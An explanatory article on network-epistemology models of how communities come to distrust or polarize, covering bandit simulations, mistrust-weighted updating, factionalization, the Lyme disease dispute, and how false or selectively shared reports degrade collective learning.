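# How AI-generated content could tip communities into self-reinforcing distrust: models, evidence and remedies

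## What is self-reinforcing distrust, and how is it modelled?

Self-reinforcing distrust is distrust whose effects cause more distrust. When members of a community begin to doubt their sources, they may ignore good evidence, or honest sources may give up and leave. Either way, the community has worse information and more reason to doubt it. AI-generated content has drawn new attention to this possibility because it makes it easy to persuade people and to fabricate convincing material. Whether either could start such a decline depends on how people form beliefs from one another's reports. Researchers were studying that question with mathematical models well before current AI systems existed.

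People check very little of what they believe. A patient who takes a new drug has not seen the trial, and the doctor who prescribes it has usually only read about it. Alfano and Klein (2019), in *Trust in a Social and Digital World*, describe people as relying on "epistemic networks of peers, authorities, and strangers" for the truth about things they cannot check themselves. In the models, trust is the weight a person gives to a report from such a network, measured by how much it changes her mind compared with making the same observation herself. A report she fully trusts changes her mind as much as her own observation would, and one she does not trust at all has no effect.

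*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a survey of network epistemology, defines the field as the study of how the structure of a social network influences the way people acquire, pass on and abandon beliefs. Much of the work uses simulations because an experimenter can rearrange who talks to whom among ten people, but hardly among ten thousand. The simulated people, or agents, usually hold a credence, the probability from 0 to 1 that an agent gives to a claim. An agent with a credence of 0.54 that a new drug is better than the old one thinks there is a 54 percent chance that it is.

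A community of such agents can end up in several states. In convergence, everyone settles on the same answer, true or false. In polarization, as *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) uses the term, subgroups hold stable, opposed beliefs even though there is a fact of the matter. In general disbelief, members discount nearly all reports, including true ones. People in a polarized community can still trust their own camp a great deal, whereas under general disbelief each person relies on what she already thought and what she can see for herself.

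People can come to agree on a falsehood because they trust one another. If a misleading result reaches everybody and everybody gives it full weight, nobody is left to disagree. Under general disbelief, good evidence circulates but changes nobody's mind. *Ignorance in Social Networks*, a simulation study, makes a related distinction between two ways disinformation causes ignorance, which are error (false belief) and omission (agnosticism). A forged drug trial that doctors believe produces error, while a flood of forged trials that leads doctors to disregard the real ones produces omission. The difference matters for remedies because advice to be more sceptical may reduce error but increase omission.

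### The bandit model

Most of the simulations relevant to these questions descend from the bandit model, which the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998 and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied to the study of science in 2007. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The agents face a machine with two arms and want to pull the one that pays more often.

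Suppose a group of doctors has an old drug, A, and a new one, B. The doctors know that A works half the time. B works with probability 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, for some fixed e. They know the size of e but not whether B is better or worse than A. In the simulations B is better, and the question is whether the doctors find out.

Each doctor starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, a doctor whose credence is above 0.5 gives B to n patients and counts the successes, k, while a doctor whose credence is below 0.5 prescribes A. Each doctor then sees her own results and those of her neighbours, the doctors linked to her in the network, and revises her credence before the next round. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning*, a 2026 chapter on models of this kind, describes Zollman's agents as "fully myopic", meaning that they always test the treatment they expect to work best and never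 try the other one just to learn about it.

The agents revise by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the credence divided by one minus the credence. To update, an agent multiplies her odds by the probability of the observed results if B is better, divided by their probability if B is worse. If B is better, k successes and n − k failures have a probability proportional to (0.5 + e)^k × (0.5 − e)^(n − k). If B is worse, the two brackets change places. Dividing one by the other gives

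new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(2k − n)

The exponent 2k − n is just the number of successes minus the number of failures.

If e = 0.1, B works either 60 or 40 percent of the time. Suppose a doctor with a credence of 0.5 tries it on ten patients and seven recover. The fraction is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the exponent is 14 − 10, or 4, so her odds grow by a factor of 1.5^4, about 5.06. They were 1 to 1 and are now about 5.06 to 1, which makes her credence about 0.835. Three recoveries would have lowered it to about 0.165, and five would have left it at 0.5. If a neighbour also reports results, the exponents add, so a doctor who fully trusts her neighbours gives their results the same weight as her own.

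Results from A never enter the formula, because everyone already knows how well A works and more patients on it would reveal nothing about B. Only doctors who lean towards B produce useful evidence, and if unlucky results persuade all of them that B is worse, the evidence stops. Every doctor's credence is then below 0.5, so they all prescribe A. Nothing in the model can then change their minds, so the community keeps its false belief that A is better.

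With e = 0.1, a batch of ten patients has about one chance in six of containing more failures than successes, even though B is better. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives a small example of how such results can lead researchers to abandon a better treatment. Four medical researchers have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is superior. Only the two with credences above 0.5 test it, and both get mildly discouraging results. Each result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four researchers hear both results, and their credences drop to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. These are all below 0.5, so no one tests the treatment again. If the treatment is better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

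None of the researchers lied, reasoned badly or distrusted a colleague. A little less communication would have helped. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own disappointing result, her credence would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run a second experiment, which might have corrected the first.

### Can a community communicate too much?

Bala and Goyal had already found a case in which extra communication does harm. They proved that agents in an infinitely long line, each seeing only the neighbour on either side, are certain to reach the right answer under mild assumptions about initial beliefs. When they added a "royal family", a few agents whom everyone can see, success was no longer guaranteed, because a run of bad results in the royal family could discourage the entire population at once.

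Real communities are finite, so Zollman simulated small ones. He compared three arrangements: a cycle, in which agents sit in a ring and see only the two beside them; a wheel, which is a cycle plus one agent whom everyone sees; and a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone. Over 10,000 runs for each size, the cycle reached the truth most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The order for speed was the reverse. He then tested every possible network of up to six agents. Among the networks of six, success rates lay between 80 and 90 percent, and the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, with sparser networks doing better. In four of the five most reliable networks, cutting any link would have split the group in two.

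Sparse networks can be more reliable because a misleading batch of results discourages only a few neighbours, while agents further away go on testing B and eventually pass back better results. When Zollman compared the complete six-agent network with the most reliable one, about four times as many agents in the complete network switched option after a disappointing round. But good results also spread slowly in a sparse network, which is why its agents take so long to agree.

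Later writers named this the Zollman effect, and some drew practical lessons from it about how much scientists should hear of one another's work. Zollman had used a very hard problem, in which option B succeeded with probability 0.501 and A with probability 0.5, but he reported that the three networks ranked the same way for any setting of the parameters. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that they did not. They ran at least 10,000 simulations at each of a wide range of settings. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per agent per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points once B succeeded with probability 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525 and above.

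A rough calculation shows why. When B's true success rate is 0.501, about 46 percent of batches of 1,000 trials contain more failures than successes. Pooling the results of five agents only reduces this to about 44 percent. At a rate of 0.525, failures outnumber successes in about 5 percent of single batches, and in the pooled results of five agents only about once in 5,000 rounds. Agents in a complete network see all the results, so the combined evidence would almost never mislead them.

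The effect also shrinks when each agent gathers more data per round, and when the community is large. With 100 agents and the very small difference between the options that Zollman used, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the complete network reached the truth in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few communities would wait that much longer to remove an error rate of less than one percent.

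They never saw the effect reverse in this model, so it remains possible, as Zollman found, that sharing less can protect a community from premature and false agreement when the problem is hard, inquirers are few and data is scarce. They doubt that this result should guide real institutions, because nobody knows which real communities meet those narrow conditions, and communities can get the same protection without withholding evidence. Scientists can be stubborn, keep exploring options that look inferior, or refuse to settle a question until they have a set amount of data. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which agents sometimes try the option they think is worse, the complete network outperforms the cycle once agents do this often enough. Zollman has since accepted the main point. In his 2025 survey, he writes that the value of diverse behaviour depends critically on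 how difficult the problem is. He adds that in several laboratory experiments where groups searched for good solutions, limiting what people saw of one another's work sometimes improved the result.

More recent work has found that abundant communication can do harm even when nobody stops testing. In *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents who each start with one piece of evidence and then meet in pairs to exchange more. The agents are honest, pass on their best evidence for both sides in proportion to their beliefs, and update perfectly. When they could exchange a great deal, they came to agree on the truth if they met more or less at random, but split into confident, opposed camps if they strongly preferred like-minded partners. The split arose because agents whose first evidence was wrong mostly collected more wrong evidence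 from each other. Here too, the problem was worst when evidence was weak, and it eased as the average quality of the evidence rose.

The agents in that simulation polarize even though none of them distrusts another. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) describes another way a split can arise. Its agents choose between two historical theories of combustion. In one, burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and in the other, it takes up oxygen. Half the agents observe how much gas a burning material absorbs, and half observe how its mass changes. When the two groups told each other only what each theory predicts, they settled on different theories. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both settled on oxygen. A divided public is therefore weak evidence of distrust by itself. Stronger evidence would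 have to show that people hear a report and give it less weight than it deserves.

The basic bandit model cannot show self-reinforcing distrust, because its agents trust every report and every report is accurate. Its agents can only end up agreeing, whether on the truth or on a falsehood. To produce distrust, a modeller has to let agents discount what they hear, for instance by giving less weight to colleagues whose beliefs differ from their own, or give them reason to doubt by making some reporters unreliable.

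## Can people who share honest evidence stop believing one another?

Honest people can stop believing one another if each judges a report by how much she agrees with the person who made it. O'Connor and Weatherall showed this by changing one assumption in the bandit model. Their agents still choose between a familiar treatment, A, and an uncertain but better one, B, and still report their results truthfully. But each agent now trusts a colleague's results less the further the colleague's credence is from her own.

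The agents form a complete network, so they all receive the same evidence. When they split, they do so because they give that evidence different weights, whereas agents in the simulation by Stein and colleagues split because they mostly meet like-minded partners.

### Updating on a doubtful report

Bayes' rule in its usual form is for evidence that an agent accepts as certain. For doubtful evidence, O'Connor and Weatherall use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose Ian tells Jill that he observed some evidence, E, and let H be the hypothesis that B is better. Jill works out what her credence in H would be if E really happened, and what it would be if E did not happen. She then averages the two, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is:

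P_f(H) = P_i(H | E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H | not E) × P_f(not E)

Here P_i stands for Jill's probabilities before Ian's report, P_f for her probabilities after it, and the vertical bar means "given".

Jeffrey's rule leaves open how far Jill should believe Ian. O'Connor and Weatherall settle that with a trust rule:

P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d·m) × (1 − P_i(E))

The distance d is the difference between Jill's credence and Ian's, and m is the strength of mistrust. The term min(1, d·m) is d·m or 1, whichever is smaller. If Jill and Ian have the same credence, d is 0 and she is certain that E happened. Once d·m reaches 1, Ian's report doesn't change how likely she thinks E is. With m = 2, this happens when their credences differ by 0.5 or more.

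Suppose that B works with probability 0.7 if it is better and 0.3 if it is worse. Jill's credence that it is better is 0.3, Ian's is 0.7, and m = 2. Ian treats one patient and reports a success. Before hearing this, Jill gave a success a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Her credence would rise to 0.5 if she were sure of the success and fall to about 0.155 if she were sure of a failure. Their credences differ by 0.4, so d·m = 0.8, and she now gives the success a probability of P_f(E) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.536. Her new credence that B is better is 0.5 × 0.536 + 0.155 × 0.464, or about 0.34.

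There is a shorter way to get the same answer. Putting the trust rule into Jeffrey's rule and simplifying gives

new credence = old credence + (1 − d·m) × (credence under full trust − old credence)

as long as d·m is no more than 1. Jill moves one fifth of the way from 0.3 to 0.5, because 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a variant in which d·m can exceed 1. When it does, the fraction becomes negative and Jill moves away from what the evidence supports, which they call anti-updating. People might do this if they expect a source to mislead them. If Ian's credence were 0.9, d·m would be 1.2, and his report of a success would lower Jill's credence from 0.3 to 0.26.

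### How a good result can widen a gap

As beliefs move apart, trust falls, which drives beliefs further apart. O'Connor and Weatherall illustrate this loop with two agents whose credences in treatment B are 0.6 and 0.3. Only the optimist tests B, which works 60 percent of the time. She tries it on ten patients, and seven recover. Her credence rises to 0.88. The doubter's rises to 0.45, but would have reached 0.68 if he had fully trusted her report. These figures fit a distrust multiplier of m = 2, at which he gave the report 40 percent of its full weight. The gap between their credences has now grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so he will give her next report only 14 percent of its full weight.

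This doubter could still change his mind. If seven of the optimist's next ten patients also recovered, his credence would rise just above 0.5 and he would begin testing B himself. But if he had started at 0.2, the first seven recoveries would have raised his credence only to 0.27, leaving him more than 0.5 below the optimist, at 0.88. He would then ignore all her later reports unless bad results lowered her credence. He would learn nothing about B from his own patients either, because he prescribes A. In a larger community, colleagues with middling credences could still persuade him, but good results would raise their credences too, possibly until he ignored them as well.

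This is self-reinforcing distrust in a simple form, and it starts with an accurate report of a good result.

### How often do communities split?

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 agents. They varied B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.8, the number of trials each agent ran per round from 1 to 100, and m from 0 to 3. They ran each combination 1,000 times. They counted a run as polarized when every agent either had a credence above 0.99 or had one of 0.5 or below and was too far from the believers to be influenced by them.

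When agents ignored the reports they distrusted, 50 percent of all runs ended in polarization, 40 percent in agreement on the truth and 10 percent in agreement on the falsehood. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these shares too seriously, because they depend on which settings the experimenters chose. The shares also depend on the definition of polarization, which includes runs where only one of 20 agents holds out.

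At m = 0, the agents trust everyone and always end up agreeing. At m = 1, they discount one another's evidence but never completely, because their credences always differ by less than 1. They still always end up agreeing, but it takes two to three times as long on average, and for much of that time they can look just as divided as a community that will never agree. Lasting splits become possible only above m = 1. At m = 1.1, an agent with a credence of 0.04 ignores a colleague at 0.99. At m = 2, anyone below 0.49 ignores that colleague, and this includes nearly everyone who still prefers A.

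Polarization was less common when B was much better than A, which made the evidence clearer, but with enough mistrust almost every community still split. Stronger mistrust also left a larger share of agents believing the falsehood, because the doubters ignored the colleagues who were testing B. Anti-updating usually made this worse, and drove the doubters' credences below 0.01.

O'Connor and Weatherall admit that their trust formula is arbitrary. They got similar results from differently shaped curves, provided that reports stopped persuading anyone whose beliefs were far enough from the reporter's. When trust shrank with the distance between beliefs but never reached zero, the community did not split permanently, though agreement could take so long that the outcome was practically the same.

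All these splits are polarization rather than general disbelief. The believers still trust one another fully because their credences are nearly the same.

### The dispute over chronic Lyme disease

O'Connor and Weatherall had in mind a real dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that the rheumatologist Allen Steere identified in the mid-1970s among patients in and around Lyme, Connecticut. A course of antibiotics is often enough to treat it. By the early 1990s Steere worried that doctors were using Lyme as a catch-all diagnosis and prescribing harmful antibiotics to people who did not need them. Other doctors, and thousands of patients, believe that the infection can survive a short course and that long intravenous treatment helps. During the 1990s Steere received death threats from patients.

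Doctors on both sides treat such patients, read the same articles and seem to want to relieve the same suffering. Those who believe in chronic Lyme cite experiments in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. The majority cite randomized trials in which long-term antibiotics did not help. Many in the majority consider their opponents quacks, while the opponents suspect Steere and his colleagues of serving industry interests.

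The model shows how such a split could arise without bribery, incompetence or wishful thinking, but it cannot show that this one did. In the model, all agents produce equally good evidence, but a randomized trial is usually better evidence about a treatment than a doctor's experience with her own patients. Some of the majority's distrust may therefore be deserved.

O'Connor and Weatherall suggested that a neutral group might write reviews that both camps would believe. The National Academies, an independent US advisory body, has since convened an expert committee on chronic illnesses associated with Lyme infection. Around 10 to 20 percent of people who contract Lyme disease develop persistent symptoms, according to *Research Funders Should Prioritize Finding Treatments to Ease Symptoms of Chronic Illnesses* (2025), the National Academies' announcement of the committee's report. The report,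 *Charting a Path Toward New Treatments for Lyme Infection-Associated Chronic Illnesses* (2025), found no validated treatment for these patients and recommended developing treatments that improve their lives while research into the causes continues.

The dispute continued in May 2026, when the US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a plan to tackle Lyme disease. Cara (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s New Lyme Plan Is More Conspiracy Than Science*, welcomed its extra research funding but objected that other parts rest on the unsupported idea that Lyme routinely causes chronic infections which ordinary antibiotics cannot treat. The physician Jake Scott made a similar complaint in *The wrong cure*, an opinion piece published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The continued disagreement is weak evidence about whether neutral reviews work, because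 a year is a short time in a dispute that has lasted for decades.

### How distrust spreads to unrelated questions

People who disagree about one subject often disagree about seemingly unrelated ones. In the United States, for instance, people who reject climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership carries little risk. A common explanation is that an ideology or personality type leads people to both beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, showed that trust alone could produce the same pattern.

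Their agents face two unrelated bandit problems, and each agent decides whom to believe by looking at both. Each agent's credences on the two questions can be plotted as a point on a square, and the distance d between two agents is now the straight-line distance between their points. Suppose that Jill and Ian differ by 0.3 about a new treatment, and that m = 1.5. If only that question counted, d·m would be 0.45 and Jill would move 55 percent as far as a fully trusting listener. But if they also differ by 0.6 on the other question, the distance becomes √(0.3² + 0.6²), or about 0.67. That makes d·m slightly more than 1, so Jill ignores what Ian reports about the treatment because of an unrelated disagreement.

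In one set of simulations, half the agents began certain of the truth about an old question and the other half certain of the falsehood. The two camps' beliefs are then always at least 1 apart, so at m = 1 or above, neither camp learns anything from the other. Each has to settle the new question as if it were a smaller, separate community, and by chance one may get it right while the other gets it wrong. When the agents polarized on the new question, the split matched the old division more closely than it would have if trust had been set separately for each question. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the old division could just as well be political party or some other identity.

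Factions also formed when the agents started with random credences on both questions, and when there were three questions. The link between beliefs was strongest at moderate levels of mistrust. At high levels, the agents split into up to four camps, one for each combination of answers to two questions. True beliefs generally became rarer as mistrust grew, but they became slightly more common under very mild mistrust when the agents were already divided on the old question. Weatherall and O'Connor think mild mistrust slowed learning enough to prevent some premature agreement, much as sparse networks do in Zollman's simulations.

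A blogger independently reproduced the three-question version for *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In a run with 200 agents and m = 2, some agents found the truth on all three questions, and the rest formed factions that were each wrong on at least one. Both the blogger's code and the original model move each agent by the fraction 1 − d·m, so their trust rules are equivalent, although the blogger thought the code's rule was simpler.

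These simulations show that factions can form without a shared ideology, but not how much ideology contributes to real factions. The result also depends on the assumption that every extra disagreement increases the distance between two agents. Weatherall and O'Connor note that agents might instead judge a colleague by the question on which they agree most, in which case each new subject would give them another chance to find common ground.

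### When people share opinions instead of data

O'Connor and Weatherall's agents have no memory of past disagreements, so two agents trust each other again as soon as their credences come back together. *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson, 2013) describes a model in which trust depends on past interactions. It runs on Laputa, a program Olsson developed with Staffan Angere. The agents consider a single claim and send one another messages for or against it, which can stand for opinions or new arguments. Each agent also keeps an estimate of every source's reliability, meaning the chance that its messages are right. She trusts a source if her estimate is above 0.5, and expects it to be wrong more often than right if her estimate is below 0.5.

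If an agent has credence c in the claim and estimates a source's reliability at t, a message in favour changes her credence to

c·t / (c·t + (1 − c)(1 − t))

With c = 0.6 and t = 0.38, a message supporting the claim lowers her confidence in it from 0.6 to about 0.48. Her trust in the source also changes, rising if the message fits what she already believes and falling if it surprises her.

Olsson followed two agents who leaned towards the claim and argued sincerely but distrusted each other (t = 0.38). At first both argued for the claim, and each took the other's argument as a reason to doubt it. One soon doubted it enough to start arguing against it, which the other, still distrustful, took as evidence in favour. From then on, every exchange made both more confident in their opposite views. Their trust in each other also fell further, because each kept hearing surprising messages from someone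 she already distrusted.

The same feedback can also build trust. When Olsson simulated 1,000 groups whose members trusted one another and leaned slightly towards the claim, nearly everyone became almost certain of it within ten rounds. In a simulation with two agents, their trust in each other rose along with their confidence. Groups that lean towards a falsehood become certain in the same way, so rising trust does not guarantee that their beliefs are accurate.

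Some evidence suggests that people do judge sources like this. Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, cites experiments by Collins and colleagues in which people rated a source as less reliable after it made an unexpected claim. But he also reviews later Laputa simulations, in which all 285 kinds of group polarized to some degree. Groups still polarized when the experimenters stopped the agents from revising their trust, though more slowly. In Laputa, then, differences in initial belief and trust can split a group even without falling trust, which speeds up the split.

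### Is it a mistake to distrust people who disagree?

O'Connor and Weatherall defend their agents' rule as reasonable, though not as rational "with a capital 'R'". They argue that nobody can observe a colleague's reliability directly, and that someone who trusts her own judgement has grounds to think a person who keeps reaching different conclusions is less reliable. They add that a scientist who accepted data from known quacks would be irresponsible.

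One reason for caution is that the order in which reports arrive can change what an agent ends up believing, as a reader of the LessWrong post observed. Suppose that Jill has a credence of 0.5, two colleagues both have 0.6, and m = 2. B works either 60 or 40 percent of the time. One colleague reports seven recoveries among ten patients and the other reports three. The results cancel out, so full trust would leave Jill at 0.5 in either order. Under the trust rule, she ends at 0.52 if she hears the good result first and 0.33 if she hears the bad result first. She would then prescribe B in the first case and A in the second, on the same evidence. This happens because the first report changes her credence, and so changes her distance from the second colleague and the weight she gives his report.

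No small repair would remove this flaw, because trust that depends on an agent's current beliefs must also depend on what the agent happened to hear earlier. The flaw counts against the rule as a standard of good reasoning, but it may not count against the rule as a description of people, since first impressions plausibly affect whom people listen to next.

Philosophers disagree about whether ideal reasoners could polarize predictably. Olsson argues that they could, because two people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly may start with different views of a source and so draw opposite conclusions from what it tells them. He adds that a group's average credence in the truth can rise while the group polarizes, but his simplest example is weak support for this. One person moves from 0.75 to near certainty of the truth, and the other from 0.1 to near certainty of the falsehood. The average rises from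 0.425 to 0.5, but the second person ends up further from the truth. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarization is irrational under standard Bayesian assumptions, however people distribute their trust. He thinks it can be rational, but only without those assumptions.

The LessWrong post raises a more practical objection. O'Connor and Weatherall present the rule as sensible for an individual but harmful for the group. The post argues that the real problem is that the agents misjudge one another, treating disagreement as a sign of misleading evidence when nobody's evidence is misleading.

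That is a fair description of the model, and its makers largely accept it. In the lecture slides *Polarization and Factionalization*, Weatherall (2025) says a major limitation is that all the agents are good at testing the world and none tries to mislead the others. Distrust can only do harm in such a community, but real people seldom know that they are in one. Another reader of the post suggested that distrusting those who disagree might work better than full trust if agents sometimes misreported results to favour what they already believed.

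## What happens when some of the evidence is false?

Distrust mostly does harm when every report in a community is accurate, but when some are false it might protect people, possibly with drawbacks. In *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024) tested a form of distrust that ignores who agrees with whom. They imagine an oracle that tells doctors what percentage of their colleagues report drug results accurately, but not which colleagues do. The doctors can keep believing every report or discount all reports equally.

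### Random reports and reversed reports

The simulations use the bandit model again but add one parameter, reliability (r), which is the chance that any given doctor reports her results accurately.

In some simulations, the unreliable doctors report at random. They are equally likely to report a recovery or a failure, whatever happened to the patient, perhaps because they have terrible memories or don't care what is true. In other simulations, they try to deceive by reversing every patient's outcome, so if 34 out of 64 patients recover, they report 30 recoveries. The model works the same way whether a false report comes from a careless colleague, a paid liar or an AI system.

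Ball and colleagues compare two responses. Under full trust, agents update on every report as if it were accurate. The paper calls these agents "gullible", but it also argues in their favour that an agent has no specific reason to doubt any particular colleague. Under discounting, an agent gives each reported result a probability of r and updates by Jeffrey's rule, the averaging rule that O'Connor and Weatherall used.

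Each community had 64 agents in a complete network, and each agent who favoured B tried it on 64 patients per round. With e = 0.001, B worked 50.1 percent of the time, which makes the problem very hard. Ball and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each setting. A run ended when every credence was above 0.99 (the community had settled on the truth), when every credence was below 0.5 (it had settled on the falsehood), or after 20,000 rounds.

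| False reports | r | Reached truth, full trust | Reached truth, discounting | Median rounds to truth, full trust | Median rounds to truth, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 321 | 321 |
| Random | 0.75 | 97.2% | 97.4% | 399 | 450 |
| Random | 0.5 | 86.2% | 97.7% | 597 | 610 |
| Random | 0.25 | 70.0% | 96.9% | 847 | 1,315 |
| Reversed | 0.75 | 87.2% | 97.6% | 610 | 415 |
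| Reversed | 0.5 | 39.8% | 98.4% | 1,118 | 633 |
| Reversed | 0.25 | 1.8% | 93.8% | 459 | 1,238 |

The percentages exclude runs that had not settled on an answer by round 20,000. The most in any setting was 43, with random reports and discounting at r = 0.25. Runs that settled on the falsehood usually took longer, so some of the 43 would probably have done so too. If all of them had, the success rate for that setting would be 88.6 percent instead of 96.9 percent. Medians are a safer guide to speed than the published averages, one of which is 39,323 rounds, nearly twice the maximum length of a run.

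### Why full trust fails

A short calculation explains most of the full-trust results. If B is better, an accurate report shows an average success rate of 0.5 + e and a reversed report shows 0.5 − e. When a share r of reports is accurate and the rest are reversed, the average report shows

r × (0.5 + e) + (1 − r) × (0.5 − e) = 0.5 + (2r − 1)e

The average report therefore leans towards the truth by (2r − 1)e. At r = 0.75 the lean is half of e, because the quarter of reports that are reversed cancel another quarter that are accurate. At r = 0.5 the lean is zero, and below that the average report leans towards the falsehood, so listening to more colleagues moves people further from the truth.

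Random reports show an average success rate of 0.5. If a share r of reports is accurate and the rest are random, the overall average is r × (0.5 + e) + (1 − r) × 0.5, or 0.5 + r·e. As r falls, this average moves closer to 0.5 but never crosses it. Reversed reports weaken the evidence more because they also cancel out accurate ones.

If the harm depends only on the lean, random reports at r = 0.5 should do as much as reversed reports at r = 0.75, since both leave a lean of half of e. In the simulations, fully trusting communities reached the truth in 86.2 percent of runs with the random reports and 87.2 percent with the reversed ones, so one doctor who reverses her results does about as much harm as two who make them up.

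Even when the evidence leans slightly towards the truth, bad luck can leave a community with a false belief. The weaker the lean, the longer good evidence takes to build up, and the more chances there are for a run of failures to stop everyone from testing B. Fully trusting agents make this more likely because they treat each report as stronger evidence than it is.

When half the reports are reversed, the evidence favors neither side on average and luck decides the outcome. Yet the communities found the truth in 39.8 percent of runs rather than 50, because agreeing on the falsehood takes less luck. Among 64 random starting credences, the highest is typically about 0.985 and the lowest about 0.015. The community agrees on the falsehood when enough failures bring the highest credence down to 0.5, which divides the odds by about 64. It agrees on the truth when enough successes lift the lowest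 credence above 0.99, which multiplies the odds by more than 6,000. Each extra success or failure changes the odds by the same factor, so agreeing on the truth takes about twice as many extra results as agreeing on the falsehood. By chance alone, communities would therefore find the truth in roughly one run in three, a little less often than in the simulations.

False reports also bear on whether a community can communicate too much. Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse networks had an advantage only when the problem was hard and the community small. Ball and Freeborn report in a talk abstract, *Structure Meets Strategy in the Misinformation Age* (2025), that misinformation extends this advantage to larger networks, where better-connected communities are faster but less often right. This fits the calculation, because false reports weaken the average evidence and so make any problem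 harder.

### Does discounting really work this well?

Discounting appears to solve the problem almost completely. Even when three quarters of the doctors reversed their results, 93.8 percent of the runs that settled reached the truth. But the rule Ball and colleagues describe does not explain this success.

They give the rule in an endnote, which sets the agent's final probability for a reported result equal to r. Putting this into Jeffrey's rule and simplifying gives

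new credence = old credence + ((r − p) / (1 − p)) × (credence under full trust − old credence)

Here p is the probability the agent gave to that exact report before hearing it. Each report gives the number of recoveries among 64 patients, and even the most likely number has a probability of about 0.1. So when r = 0.25, the fraction (r − p) / (1 − p) lies between about 0.17 and 0.25. Because this fraction is positive, a report of mostly failures still lowers the agent's credence, though by much less than if the agent fully trusted it. When three quarters of reports are reversed, agents who follow this rule should therefore still move towards the falsehood, but more slowly.

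The rule cannot have succeeded by having agents read reports backwards, counting each reported failure as a success. That could work if agents knew that most reports were reversed, but the same rule also succeeded with random reports at r = 0.25. Those reports still point towards the truth on average, so reading them backwards would mislead agents.

With no false reports, the median successful run took 321 rounds. If agents learned from the accurate reports and the false ones had no effect, we would expect runs to take about 321/r rounds, which is 428, 642 and 1,284 for reliabilities (r) of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The discounting communities came close to these times, taking 450, 610 and 1,315 rounds with random reports, and 415, 633 and 1,238 with reversed ones. A rule that treats all reports alike should not produce this result.

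Ball and colleagues do not resolve this. The cause may be how their program applies the rule, which other researchers can check because the code is public. Until someone does, the full-trust results deserve more confidence because a simple calculation predicts them. The success of discounting at low reliability remains weak evidence that general scepticism protects a community.

Ball and colleagues also conclude that discounting is more accurate but usually slower. They compare this to the choice the philosopher William James described in 1896 between avoiding error and grasping the truth in good time. Their medians support the conclusion for random reports. With reversed reports, however, discounting communities were faster at both r = 0.75 and r = 0.5. They mention only the result at r = 0.5, as an anomaly. The comparison at r = 0.25 means little because only nine fully trusting communities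 reached the truth.

### A few well-placed sources

In a complete network, every unreliable agent's reports reach everyone. Real networks are less evenly connected, so Ball and colleagues also ran simulations on a record of who emailed whom at a European research institution, with 1,005 members and 24,929 links. Reports traveled in the same direction as the emails, and all the agents were fully trusting. Running these simulations until everyone agreed would have taken too long, so the team ran ten per setting, for up to 25,000 rounds each, and tracked the average credence in the truth.

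With no false reports, the median run took 10,200 rounds to reach an average credence of 0.9. When about a quarter of the members, chosen at random, made up their results, the median run took 18,450 rounds, or 81 percent longer. When only the ten most central members (those who had emailed the most people) were unreliable, random reports lengthened the median time by up to 27 percent, and reversed reports by up to 60 percent.

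These are the largest delays at any of four levels of average credence. The 27 percent figure is for the time to reach an average of 0.6, which rose from 550 to 700 rounds, and the team recorded credences only every hundred rounds. Random reports from the ten central members increased the time to reach an average of 0.9 by only 7 percent. Reversed reports increased it by 31 percent, which is harder to dismiss, although it still rests on ten runs.

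Ten members are only 1 percent of this network, so they did far more damage per person than the randomly chosen quarter. General discounting would do little to limit that damage. When 99 percent of members are reliable, an agent who matches her trust to the average reliability will barely discount anything, including what she hears from the few unreliable people who reach the most listeners. For that reason, Ball and colleagues did not simulate discounting in this case.

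### Misleading people with true results

A campaign can mislead people without a single false report. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a strategy that the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced through the US tobacco industry's internal documents. In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to tumours in mice, the heads of six tobacco companies agreed to use science to counter such findings. The research committee they created sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers, promoting studies that happened to favour the industry and questioning the others. Many of the favourable studies came from independent scientists.

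The model adds two kinds of agent to a community of scientists working on the bandit problem. Policy makers do no research, start out doubting that B is better, and update their beliefs using results from some or all of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policy makers only those in which B did badly. He does not fabricate results or influence the scientists. In many of the simulations, the scientists became nearly certain that B is better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it is not.

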